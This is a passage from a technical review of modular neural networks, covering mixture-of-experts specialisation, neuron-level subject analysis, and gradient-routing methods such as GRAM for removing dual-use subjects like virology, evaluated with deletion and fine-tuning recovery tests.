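| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

Training minimises this quantity, so it prefers the first outcome. The second is the collapse that Mittal and colleagues observed, and in the third every module works equally on everything. Neither objective uses the class labels, which affect the modules only through the ordinary error on the answer. (Researchers can also assign data to modules by label, a method that a later section covers.)

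Rossigneux and Haroun compared four competing modules with an ordinary network and with the clusterability method. They measured specialisation by how much knowing which module is strongest reveals about a picture's class. With four modules, this measure can be at most 1.39.

| Network | ImageNet-100 accuracy | Specialisation | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.036 | 47.8% | 0.114 |
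| Clustered weights | 57.7% | 0.049 | 49.0% | 0.139 |
| Competing modules | 57.8% | 0.649 | 48.9% | 0.493 |

These results support the claim about roles but not the claim about accuracy. Clustering reduced accuracy by 1.1 percentage points on ImageNet-100, about as much as competition did, and did not reduce it on CIFAR-100. With 16 modules, the clustered network was slightly more accurate than the competing one (57.6% compared with 56.8%).

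The competing modules divided the classes into recognisable groups. Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, went to the same module about three times as often as they would by chance. But the groups were only partly stable. Of the pairs of classes that shared a module in a network with four modules, 28% also shared one in a separately trained network with eight, compared with 14% by chance. If each of the four groups had simply split in half, the figure would have been about 48%.

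Rossigneux and Haroun also assigned each class to the module that handled it most often, then removed one module at a time. The table gives the average accuracy lost, in percentage points, for the second and third hidden layers after the image-processing stage.

| Network | Second layer, module's own classes | Second layer, other classes | Third layer, own classes | Third layer, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
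| Ordinary | 32.2 | 21.6 | 19.9 | 13.1 |
| Clustered weights | 37.4 | 15.5 | 24.5 | 10.6 |
| Competing modules | 22.4 | 11.4 | 27.3 | 9.2 |

In the third layer, competition produced the largest difference between a module's own classes and the others. In the second layer, it produced a difference of only 11.0 points, compared with 10.6 for the ordinary network and 21.9 for the clustered network. But the clustered network divided the classes very unevenly, with 86 of the 100 classes in one module of its third layer, while each competing module had between 23 and 28.

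Removing a competing module from the second layer reduced average accuracy on that module's own classes from about 59% to 37%. Random guessing would score 1%, so the rest of the network could still recognise many of those pictures. An auditor who removed the "dogs" module would not eliminate the network's ability to recognise dogs, and would damage its recognition of other things.

The modules also depend on the rule that selects them. When the researchers applied competition to both layers and then left every module on, accuracy fell from 59.4% to 36.2%, apparently because the modules a picture didn't need interfered with those it used. Rossigneux and Haroun found similar accuracy and specialisation in two larger image networks, but have not tried the method on language models or on more than three layers.

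### What an auditor can conclude from the weights

An engineer can draw the strongest conclusion when connections are completely absent, because a module can't read an input that has no path to it. In the obstacle games, a strong enough penalty removed every connection between the modules, so an engineer could rule out direct communication between them without running a test.

Reading the connections also exposed a fault in a network that Soligo and colleagues trained to play Pong. The network was strongly connected to the input for the opponent's paddle position, which predicts where the ball is because the opponent always follows the ball. The network would probably fail against an opponent that played differently. The researchers removed the paddle input and retrained the network, with only a minor loss of performance. But removing an input doesn't necessarily remove the information it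 carried. If the opponent follows the ball, a network can still estimate roughly where the paddle is from the ball's position.

Weak connections between clusters are much poorer evidence of separation than absent ones. In many networks, an engineer could multiply all the weights into a neuron by ten and divide all the weights out of it by ten without changing any of the network's answers. If most of that neuron's outgoing weights cross between clusters, clusterability would rise even though the same information still crossed. Clustering one layer also doesn't stop the layers before and after it from mixing information. Golechha and colleagues note that a module several layers deep would need matching clusters in each layer.

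The right grouping may also depend on what the auditor wants to know. *Clustering Units in Neural Networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) grouped neurons by how they respond to inputs and by how they affect outputs, and found little agreement between the two groupings. The neurons that respond to dogs may not be the ones that make the network answer "dog". An auditor has to test the two roles separately, by changing the picture to see which neurons respond and by changing the neurons to see which answers change. She should then repeat the second test on arbitrary groups of the same size in an ordinary network, because the CIFAR-10 clusters seemed specialised until they were compared with such groups.

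## Mixture-of-experts language models: can an expert be treated as a unit of knowledge?

Researchers had to push most of the networks in the clustering experiments to form separate parts. Many large language models already have separate parts, because developers build them as mixtures of experts to save computing power. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models designed to be understandable, lists explicit modules as one of five design principles and mixtures of experts as the main example. If each expert held the model's knowledge of one subject, an auditor could examine the model one expert at a time. Recent experiments show that a small group of experts can be enough to answer questions on a subject, but they don't show that the rest of the model lacks knowledge of that subject.

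### How a router chooses experts

Besides its layers of attention heads, a transformer has feedforward layers, which process each position in the text separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces a feedforward layer with many smaller ones, the experts, and adds a router. For each token, the router scores every expert, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and selects the $k$ experts with the highest probabilities. Researchers call this top-k selection. The layer then adds up the selected experts' outputs, weighted by their probabilities:

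$$\text{output}(x_t) = \sum_{i \in K_t} p_t(i)\, E_i(x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the signal for token $t$, $K_t$ is the set of selected experts, $p_t(i)$ is the probability of expert $i$, and $E_i(x_t)$ is that expert's output. Some models also have shared experts, which process every token.

Each layer has its own router and experts, so expert 5 in one layer has no particular connection to expert 5 in the next. The attention layers also process every token, so no expert handles a subject entirely by itself.

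If training only rewards good predictions, a few experts can end up doing most of the work, the same collapse that Mittal and colleagues measured in small models. Developers therefore add a load-balancing penalty:

$$L_{\text{balance}} = n \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i P_i$$

where $n$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the share of tokens that went to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is that expert's average probability. Suppose there are four experts and each token goes to one of them. If the experts share the tokens and the probability equally, the penalty is 4 × (4 × 0.25 × 0.25) = 1. If one expert takes everything, it is 4 × 1 × 1 = 4.

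### Why an expert need not know a subject

Nothing in this procedure depends on what a text is about. The load-balancing penalty can even work against specialisation by subject. Developers often calculate this penalty over only a few documents at a time, which pushes the tokens of a single document towards many different experts.

Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, took the opening tokens of 12,000 documents and sorted them into 32 groups according to which experts the router favoured. In a standard model, the groups corresponded to types of word, such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. A medical article and a film review would therefore send their prepositions to much the same experts. (Claude Code, an AI programming tool, wrote the descriptions of the groups, so they are only rough summaries.)

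In their survey, Gao and colleagues likewise say that developers across the field usually optimise routing for load balancing, not to make its meaning clear. They describe three ways to make experts easier to understand: simplifying the inside of each expert, building hundreds of thousands of tiny experts in the hope that each will capture one feature, or tying the routing to tasks or languages. They also warn that researchers have no widely accepted way to measure the result, and have tested most such designs only at small or moderate scale.

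Under the survey's definition, an interpretable part must lie on the main path of the computation, so that changing it directly alters the output. An expert meets this condition whether it handles a subject, such as medicine, or a type of word, such as prepositions.

### Experts that researchers train on separate subjects

The most direct way to make an expert specialize in a subject is to train it separately from the others. In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) made several copies of one language model and trained each on a different subject, such as coding or mathematics. They then turned the copies' feedforward layers into experts, averaged all the other parameters, and fine-tuned the combined model so the router could learn where to send each token.

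*FlexOlmo* (2025) describes a model whose experts are trained separately. Each data owner can train an expert on private data without sharing it, and users can later include or exclude that expert with no further training. The researchers tested this with public data and seven specialised datasets that stood in for private ones. Adding the specialised experts to a general one improved results by a relative 41% on average.

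Separate training gives an auditor a record of the data each expert learned from, the kind of evidence Drexler wanted from knowledge metering. Suppose a hospital trains one expert on its patients' notes. If a user excludes that expert, an auditor can say that none of the others trained on those notes. But the record identifies datasets rather than subjects, and the public data may still contain plenty of medicine.

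The record of each expert's knowledge is weaker for Branch-Train-MiX. Every expert begins as a copy of the same model, so they all start with the same knowledge. The method also averages the copies' parameters outside the feedforward layers, so deleting the mathematics expert would leave part of the mathematics training behind. Fine-tuning follows the separate training, so an auditor would need to repeat earlier tests on any expert it changed.

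Wang and colleagues have a practical objection to both designs. Developers would have to label the subject of all their training text, which is difficult and often ambiguous, and a fixed list of subjects makes it harder to apply the model to new ones. Bhagia and Min had also worked on FlexOlmo. (Developers can also assign labelled data to particular modules within a single training run, which the next section covers.)

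### EMO: one pool of experts for each document

EMO, the model that Wang and colleagues built, needs no subject labels. It relies on most documents staying on one subject. During training, the router chooses a pool of experts for each document and sends every token in that document only to experts from the pool.

The pool $D$ contains the $d$ experts with the highest average probability over the document's $T$ tokens:

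$$D = \text{Top-}d\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)$$

The router then sets the probability of every other expert to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

$$\hat{p}_t(i) = \frac{p_t(i)}{\sum_{j \in D} p_t(j)} \quad \text{for } i \in D$$

Take a document of two tokens, a layer of four experts, and a pool of two:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
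| Token 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Token 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Token 1 after rescaling | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 2 after rescaling | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

Experts 1 and 2 form the pool. If each token uses one expert, a standard model would send token 2 to expert 3. EMO sends it to expert 2 because expert 3 is of little use for the rest of the document. Over many documents, this makes the same experts more likely to handle texts on similar subjects.

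Two details made this work. Wang and colleagues calculated the load-balancing penalty over many more documents at once, so that it spread different documents across the experts instead of splitting each document among them. They also chose a new pool size at random for every document. A trial model that always trained with pools of 32 scored 36.6% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, with 32 experts, but only 33.6% with all 128.

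The main model has 14 billion parameters, of which about 1 billion are active for each token. Each layer has 128 experts, including one shared expert, and uses eight of them at a time. Wang and colleagues trained it on one trillion tokens. They also trained a standard model with the same architecture on the same data.

In EMO, the 32 groups of tokens corresponded to subjects such as health, US politics and film reviews. The researchers also compared how each model used its experts on 24 kinds of web page. On a scale where 1 means identical use, most pairs of page types scored above 0.6 in the standard model and below 0.4 in EMO, especially in the later layers. The early layers showed little division by subject in either model.

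### How many experts a subject needs

With all its experts available, EMO performed slightly worse than the standard model on four of five measures.

| Test | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests, average | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers, average | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 13.9 | 12.0 |

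Wang and colleagues describe this as matching the standard model. The differences are small, but EMO also scored lower on the same four measures when they trained both models on only 130 billion tokens, so the pool rule probably does reduce performance.

The researchers then chose a separate group of experts for each subject. They ran a few example questions through the model, ranked the experts in each layer by average probability, and deleted all but the highest-ranked. A single prompt containing several solved questions was enough to choose a good group.

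| Experts kept in each layer | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8 | 18.5 | 12.0 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 17.6 | 11.7 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 16.6 | 12.2 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 14.7 | 6.9 |

EMO lost about 1 percentage point when it kept 25% of its experts and about 3 points when it kept 12.5%. The standard model lost about 10 and 15 points, respectively. A loss of 15 points would reduce its MMLU score to about 27%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers.

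EMO's losses also look larger when measured against chance. The full model scored 17.8 points above chance on MMLU. With 16 experts, an eighth of the total, it lost 2.9 of those points, or about a sixth, which is still a good result for so few experts. The averages exclude MMLU's miscellaneous "other" category. In the smaller training run, groups of 32 or 8 experts did worse on that category than models of the same size trained from scratch. Wang and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the experts have divided up the subjects, since a mixed set of questions needs more of them.

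In a preliminary test, they also fine-tuned a group of 32 experts on its own and put it back into the full model. The full model improved but did not do as well as the 32 experts had alone. An engineer who judged the full model by testing only the group would therefore have overestimated its performance.

### Subjects at the level of neurons

EMO's training encourages experts to divide up subjects. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), researchers looked for subjects inside six existing models without this training, including several from the Qwen family. Instead of whole experts, they ranked the individual neurons inside them. A neuron's importance for a subject is

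$$I_i = \|w_i\| \sqrt{\sum_t \left(p(t)\, a_i(t)\right)^2}$$

where $a_i(t)$ is the neuron's activity on token $t$, $p(t)$ is the probability that the router gives its expert (zero if the router doesn't select it), and $\|w_i\|$ is the strength of the neuron's outgoing weights. A very active neuron still scores low if the router rarely uses its expert.

Zhou and colleagues measured this on chat, code, mathematics, medicine and Chinese text, and took the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer for each subject. The sets from different texts about the same subject overlapped by 58–74%. Sets for different subjects overlapped by 15–24%, compared with 6.25% for random sets. Each subject therefore has a fairly consistent set of neurons, some of which also serve other subjects.

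These sets don't follow the boundaries between experts. For each subject, the researchers identified the experts that held more than their share of its exclusive neurons (those in no other subject's set). On average, these experts made up 13–23% of all experts and held 66–83% of the exclusive neurons. But they handled only 27–40% of the subject's routing, and 11–23% of the routing for other subjects. An engineer who deleted the "medical" experts would leave most of the medical routing in place and impair the model on other subjects too.

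This helps explain why earlier researchers disagreed about whether experts specialise. Routers send text on a given subject to certain experts more often than to others, but most experts process text on several subjects.

The neurons associated with a subject also depend on the text's format. The sets for ordinary text and multiple-choice questions on the same subject overlapped by an average of only 35%, compared with 61–67% when the format stayed the same.

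Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the models needed these neurons by disabling the top 10% for one subject at a time. Without the top neurons for code, no model scored above 0.4% on either of two programming tests. Disabling a random 10% never lowered any score on the nine tests by more than 16 points. The models as they stood clearly needed the code neurons to program, but the researchers scored each model only on tests related to the disabled set, so we don't know how much other knowledge it lost.

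The results for Chinese were less clear. One Qwen model scored 84.4% on a set of Chinese exam questions. Its score fell to 76.8% without its top neurons for ordinary Chinese text, and to 37.4% without its top neurons for Chinese multiple-choice questions. An auditor who used only ordinary text to find and remove the "Chinese neurons" would have left most of the model's ability on this exam intact. The larger drop is also hard to interpret, because the model might have lost its knowledge of Chinese or its ability to answer multiple-choice questions.

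A score can also rise after such a removal. An older Qwen model's score on a medical test rose from 14.6% to 46.4% when the researchers disabled its neurons for medical multiple-choice questions. The model had been answering "maybe" to 472 of the 500 questions, and afterwards it mostly answered "yes" or "no".

### When an expert looks finished

An expert's contents can keep changing after its share of the work has stopped changing, so a steady share is not enough to show an engineer that the expert is ready to freeze. Suppose an expert has two neurons with importance scores of 9 and 1, and later in training the scores are 1 and 9. The expert's total is 10 both times, even though a different neuron is now the more important one.

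Zhou and colleagues looked for such changes in checkpoints, copies of a model that developers save during training. They ranked the neurons in a layer by importance and the experts by the total importance of their neurons. They then measured the correlation between rankings at different checkpoints, where 1 means the order stayed the same.

| Pretraining checkpoints compared | Neurons | Experts |
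|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, neighbouring checkpoints | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| OLMoE, first and last | 0.337 | 0.433 |
| OpenMoE, neighbouring checkpoints | 0.842 | 0.916 |
| OpenMoE, first and last | 0.450 | 0.526 |

Experts appear more stable than their neurons from one checkpoint to the next. The researchers identified 240 cases in OLMoE where at most 5% of the routing moved between experts while the ranking of neurons changed noticeably. The same pattern appeared on new text in 209 of these cases. But the expert rankings changed greatly over all of pretraining, so the experts' apparent stability depends on comparing checkpoints that are close together.

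A test of specialisation would not reveal these changes either. After OLMoE's first 20 billion tokens, overlap within subjects was about 50 percentage points higher than overlap between subjects. This gap, which measures specialisation, stayed at 48 to 50 points until pretraining ended at around five trillion tokens, even though the neurons responsible for each subject kept changing and were quite different by the end.

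After pretraining, the rankings changed mostly during the first round of training on example answers, with neuron correlations of 0.97 in OLMoE and 0.85 in a third family of models, Instella. In later rounds the correlations were above 0.99. An engineer who wants to label neurons by subject should therefore wait until after that first round. Even then, a stable ranking shows only that each neuron contributes about as much as before, and what it contributes could still change.

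### Enough for a subject, or the only place that holds it

A group of experts is sufficient for a subject if the model can handle the subject with that group alone. The subject is absent from the rest of the model if the other experts can't handle it and can't recover it with a little training. A group can be sufficient without the subject being absent elsewhere, because a network can learn the same thing twice, as Csordás and colleagues found with addition.

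The experiments support different claims:

| Experiment | What the researchers did | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| *FlexOlmo* | let users exclude an expert trained on its own dataset | the other experts never trained on that dataset |
| Wang and colleagues | kept 12.5% or 25% of the experts | those experts are nearly sufficient for the subject |
| Zhou and colleagues | disabled a subject's top 10% of neurons | the rest is not sufficient without further training |

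Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a subset of neurons was sufficient for many subjects at once. When they kept the 75% of neurons that mattered most across eleven kinds of text, the six models retained 91–98% of their average performance. When they kept only half, the text used to choose the neurons became important. One Qwen model scored 4.0% on a programming test when they chose its neurons using all eleven kinds of text, and 66.8% when they used only the five that required written answers. A set of neurons can look insufficient because the engineer chose it using the wrong examples.

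None of these experiments tests whether knowledge of a subject is absent from the rest of the model. Wang and colleagues never tested how well EMO could do mathematics with only its best mathematics experts deleted. EMO's training also gives the other experts a chance to learn the subject. The pool size varied evenly from 8 to 127, so about 79% of documents had a pool of more than 32 experts (95 of the 120 possible sizes). Experts outside the best 32 for mathematics could therefore train on many mathematical documents, and the shared expert and the attention layers trained on all of them.

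This matters for some uses that Wang and colleagues propose. They suggest switching off the experts for gambling or adult content in children's products, and restricting access to the experts for biomedical knowledge that someone could misuse. In a children's product, it may be enough that the model no longer produces such text in ordinary use. But a determined user might recover dangerous biomedical knowledge by fine-tuning the remaining experts.

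To test whether a model still knows a subject after the experts for that subject are deleted, researchers could measure what the rest of the model can do, then fine-tune it briefly on the subject (elicitation by fine-tuning). They would also fine-tune a similar model that had never trained on the subject. If the model with deleted experts learned much faster, some of the knowledge had probably remained outside those experts.

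## Removable modules for dual-use knowledge

Virology can help someone develop a vaccine or a biological weapon, and cybersecurity knowledge can help someone defend a computer or break into it. Developers who want to offer such dual-use knowledge only to trusted users could put each subject in its own module and delete that module for everyone else. Researchers who build such modules have used fine-tuning to test whether the rest of the model retains knowledge of a deleted subject, a test that is missing for EMO.

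### Labels that decide which parameters learn

During training, the computer works out how a small change in each parameter would alter the error on the current example. This quantity is the parameter's gradient, and it normally determines how far the parameter moves. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed blocking some of these changes according to a label on the data. In the simplest version of the idea, training on example $z$ changes parameter $\theta_j$ to

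$$\theta_j - \eta\, m_j(z)\, \frac{\partial L(z)}{\partial \theta_j}$$

Here $L$ is the error, $\eta$ sets the size of each training step, and $m_j(z)$ is 1 if this kind of example may change the parameter and 0 otherwise. If $m_j(z)$ is always 1, this is ordinary training. In gradient routing, people decide in advance which data trains which part, whereas the router in a mixture-of-experts model learns where to send each token. The basic method restricts only learning, so the whole network is still used to predict every example.

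In one demonstration, a network compressed pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then redrew them. Cloud and colleagues routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and the digits 5 to 9 to the other 16, and added a penalty that kept the numbers small. To check the division, they trained another network to redraw every digit from the last 16 numbers alone. It redrew 5 to 9 well, but for 0 to 4 it produced nearly the same picture every time. Separate training data would not have been enough to achieve this, because a network that has only seen half of the digits normally compresses the other half well enough to redraw them too.

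### Why unlabelled knowledge gathers in the same place

Developers who have labels can leave the labelled text out of the training data, which is called data filtering, but dangerous text that the labels miss stays in. Gradient routing seems to isolate some of what a model learns from that text. In a language model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed what the model learned from predicting the word "California" to one of the many numbers that pass between its layers. Afterwards, the words most closely associated with that number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had routed only "California".

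Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption and suggest that it happens in three steps.

1. Labelled examples create useful features in the chosen part of the network.
2. Those features also help to predict related examples that have no label, so the error on them falls.
3. With less error left to correct, the rest of the network learns less from those examples.

They tested this by trying to remove stories about forests and trees from a small model. When only some of these stories had labels, deleting the routed neurons removed more than data filtering did, although the model also got worse at other stories. An alternative design, in which separate experts handled the two kinds of story, failed unless every forest story had a label. This fits the explanation, because an expert that takes no part in a prediction can't reduce that prediction's error.

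In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) found more direct evidence using a successor method called selective gradient masking. They trained a model on stories in English and Spanish, and reserved some parameters for Spanish. They then measured how strongly new stories would change each group of parameters if nothing were blocked. Spanish stories mostly changed the Spanish parameters. But both languages changed the remaining parameters by similar amounts, so the size of the changes can't fully explain why so little Spanish ended up there.

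The researchers also estimated how much knowledge reached the wrong parameters, which they call leakage. (In concept bottleneck models, leakage means extra information in a module's output.) In one run, 144 million tokens of Spanish had no label. After the researchers deleted the Spanish parameters, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English and only 965,000 tokens of Spanish. By that measure, about 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked. The share fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, but these models are all tiny.

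Researchers call the wider agenda selective modularity, because it imposes structure only on the few properties that matter for safety and leaves the rest to ordinary training. Its most ambitious goal is a capable specialist, such as a physics assistant with no knowledge of human society, cybersecurity or its own situation. These researchers accept that such structure may reduce a model's abilities too much, or may not help.

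### A shared core with removable modules

The largest test so far is Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, published in July by researchers at the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic. They call their method gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. They first sort the training text into general "core" data and one auxiliary dataset for each subject they may want to remove. Each feedforward layer then gets a large core module and a small auxiliary module for each subject. The layer adds up the outputs of whichever modules are switched on:

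$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

Here $h_{\text{in}}$ is the signal entering the layer, $E_i$ is module $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. Module 1 is the core and is always on. With four removable subjects, the setting (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) keeps the first subject and removes the other three, while (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) removes all four.

Training proceeds in batches, each from a single dataset.

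- **Auxiliary batches.** On virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. Training always updates the virology module, but updates the core only with probability $p_{\text{as}}$, the "auxiliary spread". The core here includes everything the subjects share, such as the attention layers.
- **Core batches.** On general text, the core makes the prediction and training always updates it. With probability $p_{\text{cr}}$, the "core robustness", one randomly chosen auxiliary module joins in and learns too.

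A third setting, $p_{\text{af}}$, controls how often training draws on each auxiliary dataset.

The core batches address a problem that Cloud and colleagues found in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting the neurons that held virology raised the model's error more on ordinary educational text than on virology papers, and they had to repair the model with further training. A GRAM model trains on general text both with its modules on and with them off, so deleting a module should disturb it less. But when a module was active on every core batch, the core came to depend on the modules and did badly without them.

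### The compute ratio

An error of 2.5 on virology papers and an error of 2.5 on computer code don't represent the same level of skill, so Roland and colleagues convert errors into amounts of training. They train an ordinary model, the baseline, on all the data and record how its error on each subject falls. They then find the point at which the baseline had the same error as the model they are testing:

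$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{\text{baseline steps needed to reach the tested model's error}}{\text{baseline steps needed to reach the baseline's final error}}$$

Suppose the baseline trained for 10,000 steps. If a model with its virology module deleted predicts virology as well as the baseline did at step 6,100, its compute ratio is 0.61. The researchers read the matching step from a smooth curve fitted to the baseline's errors. The curve continues past the end of training, so a model that beats the baseline has a ratio above 1.

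A model with a ratio of 0.61 may have lost much less than 39% of its knowledge. Training reduces error quickly at first and slowly later, so the last few thousand steps may make little difference. For example, if error is proportional to the number of steps raised to the power −0.1, the model at 0.61 has an error only about 5% higher than the baseline's. The exponent is invented, but the curves Roland and colleagues fitted have this general shape.

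### Removing topics from children's stories

The first experiment used two million short stories on 48 topics and a model with 26 million parameters. Four topics got their own modules: deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions. The other 44 formed the core data. For comparison, the researchers trained five filtered models from scratch, one on the core data alone and four on the core data plus one topic.

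With only the alien module on, GRAM scored 0.99 on alien stories and 0.61 on deadline stories. The corresponding filtered model scored 0.99 and 0.65. The average score for removed topics was 0.77, so removal was usually weaker than the deadline result suggests.

The researchers also tested two alternatives to filtering that use less compute. In one, they trained a model on the core data, froze it, and added a LoRA branch for each topic. The other, a post-hoc unlearning method called MaxEnt, takes a model trained on all the data and trains it further to make its predictions on the unwanted topics as uncertain as possible. The table gives average compute ratios.

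| Method | Core topics | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

For the last column, the researchers first fine-tuned each model on a small sample of the removed topics. MaxEnt recovered almost completely, so it had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. GRAM recovered about as much as the filtered models, which never had the knowledge. LoRA scored lowest on the removed topics, but it also scored lowest on core topics, so part of its low score probably reflects a weaker model.

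GRAM also worked with more modules. When the number of removable topics increased from 4 to 20, scores on core and kept topics stayed close to 0.9. Scores on removed topics rose slightly but remained between 0.65 and 0.74.

### What remains after a deletion

Deadline stories share most of their words, grammar and plot devices with other stories, so a model can predict them fairly well without being trained on any. Roland and colleagues provide good evidence that this overlap accounts for most of the model's remaining ability to predict them. They repeated the story experiment with different values of $p_{\text{as}}$, the probability that the core learns from an auxiliary batch.

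| $p_{\text{as}}$ | Core topics | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

In the first row, the core never learned from stories on the removed topics. The model still scored 0.69 on those topics after their modules were removed, which must come from general ability. Letting the core learn from every auxiliary batch improved the whole model, but the model then kept much more knowledge of the removed topics after their modules were gone. The researchers chose 0.3 for the main story experiment.

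The models' writing shows the same thing. In one prompt, a boy called Samuel wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound. With the alien module on, GRAM put a small, glowing alien in his yard. With the module off, GRAM had him see tiny robots working in the fields. A filtered model trained without alien stories also wrote about a robot.

The better standard for a deletion is the score of a model that never saw the subject. A score below that isn't necessarily an improvement, since the deletion may have damaged something that other data would have taught. An auditor who expected a score of zero would fail even a perfect deletion.

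*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a language model designed so that facts from individual articles can be removed after training. The researchers trained a billion-parameter model on about six million Wikipedia articles. In each layer, every article used 500 shared neurons and its own combination of 100 neurons from a pool of 8,000. To remove an article, they replace its combination with that of the most similar article.

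They also retrained a model without the target articles and tested both models on completing sentences from those articles. The retrained model still got some of the facts right, presumably by inferring them from related articles, so the researchers call these inferred facts. When they removed the article from their own model, it kept the inferred facts and lost the ones the retrained model got wrong. An auditor who required the model to fail on everything in the article would be requiring the researchers to remove facts it had learned elsewhere.

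Fine-tuning results need the same comparison with a model that never saw the material, because any capable model will learn some virology from virology papers. Ghosal and colleagues treated the seven Harry Potter books as one removable source, then fine-tuned the model without that source on part of the text. Its error on the rest of the text fell at about the same rate as that of a model that had never read the books. A model that had unlearned the books after ordinary training recovered within ten fine-tuning steps.

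The drawback is that building the comparison model takes a full training run, and avoiding such runs is the main reason to use removable modules. For a very large model, developers would probably have to make the comparison at smaller sizes and assume the result carries over, or train one full-size model with the most dangerous subject filtered out of its data.

### Four specialist subjects

Roland and colleagues next trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. The core data included papers from other fields in the same format, so that a virology module couldn't score well just by learning how papers are laid out.

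GRAM and LoRA both gave results close to those of data filtering on core, kept and removed subjects, while using a fifth of the total training compute. MaxEnt again lost most of its effect after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning used about half a million tokens per subject, roughly 1.3% of what the baseline was trained on. Roland and colleagues chose this amount to represent an adversary with limited resources. They expect someone with much more data or computing power could partly restore the knowledge even in a filtered model.

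In this experiment, the core learned from half of the virology batches, but training drew on the virology data three times as often as usual, so the core learned from that data about 1.5 times as often as it would in an ordinary run (0.5 × 3). Surprisingly, it still ended up close to a model that had seen no virology, perhaps because the virology module was always on for those batches and had already reduced the error. An auditor therefore can't use a record of the training data, the evidence behind Drexler's knowledge metering, to show that a GRAM core lacks virology, and has to rely on the deletion tests.

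Adjusting or removing a module can also show what it contributes. When the researchers turned the virology module up gradually from 0 to 1, the model's score on virology rose steadily to 0.98 while its score on core data barely changed. In a few sentences chosen as illustrations, deleting a module increased the error on specialist words, such as "fission" in a sentence about nuclear physics, but hardly affected ordinary words.

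GRAM did better than LoRA when several modules were on together. GRAM's virology scores stayed steady with all four modules on, a combination it had never trained on, whereas LoRA got worse in every category. Four modules that combine freely allow 16 versions of the model, and filtering would need 16 training runs to match them.

### What changes in larger models

To see whether the method would suit larger models, Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with more data for larger models. At each size they kept virology and removed the other three subjects. GRAM and LoRA performed similarly to the filtered models at every size, and the compute ratio for removed subjects fell as the models grew. The researchers speculate that a small baseline learns mostly general language, which a filtered model can learn from other text, while a large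 baseline also learns details found only in specialist papers.

A falling ratio doesn't mean that larger models know less about the removed subjects. As the researchers note in their summary of the work, the larger models are still better at these subjects in absolute terms. Each model is compared with a baseline of its own size, and that baseline improves too. These invented errors on virology, where lower is better, show how both can be true:

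| | Baseline | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Large model | 2.2 | 2.5 |

The large model falls further behind its baseline but still predicts virology much better than the small one. A developer who worries about what a user can do with the model should therefore also test its absolute ability.

Larger models also appeared to resist fine-tuning better, but the fine-tuning sample stayed at half a million tokens while the training data grew. Based on the proportions in the experiment, the sample was about a fifth of the baseline's data on each subject at the smallest model size and about 0.2% at the largest. Roland and colleagues expected the fixed sample size to help the larger models, so the trend is little evidence of how well they would resist an adversary whose resources grow with the model.

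The results at 2 and 5 billion parameters also come from single runs, and GRAM's score on virology at 5 billion was unexpectedly high. The researchers attribute the high score to a change in how they combined updates from different batches. A test at 200 million parameters supports this explanation. The same change raised the score on kept subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 and left the score on removed subjects almost unchanged.

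### When half the labels are missing

Real datasets never have perfect labels. In a test with a 400-million-parameter model, Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training data. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled half as core data. GRAM switched on every module for the unlabelled data and updated them all along with the core. The researchers hoped that absorption would send each subject to the right place.

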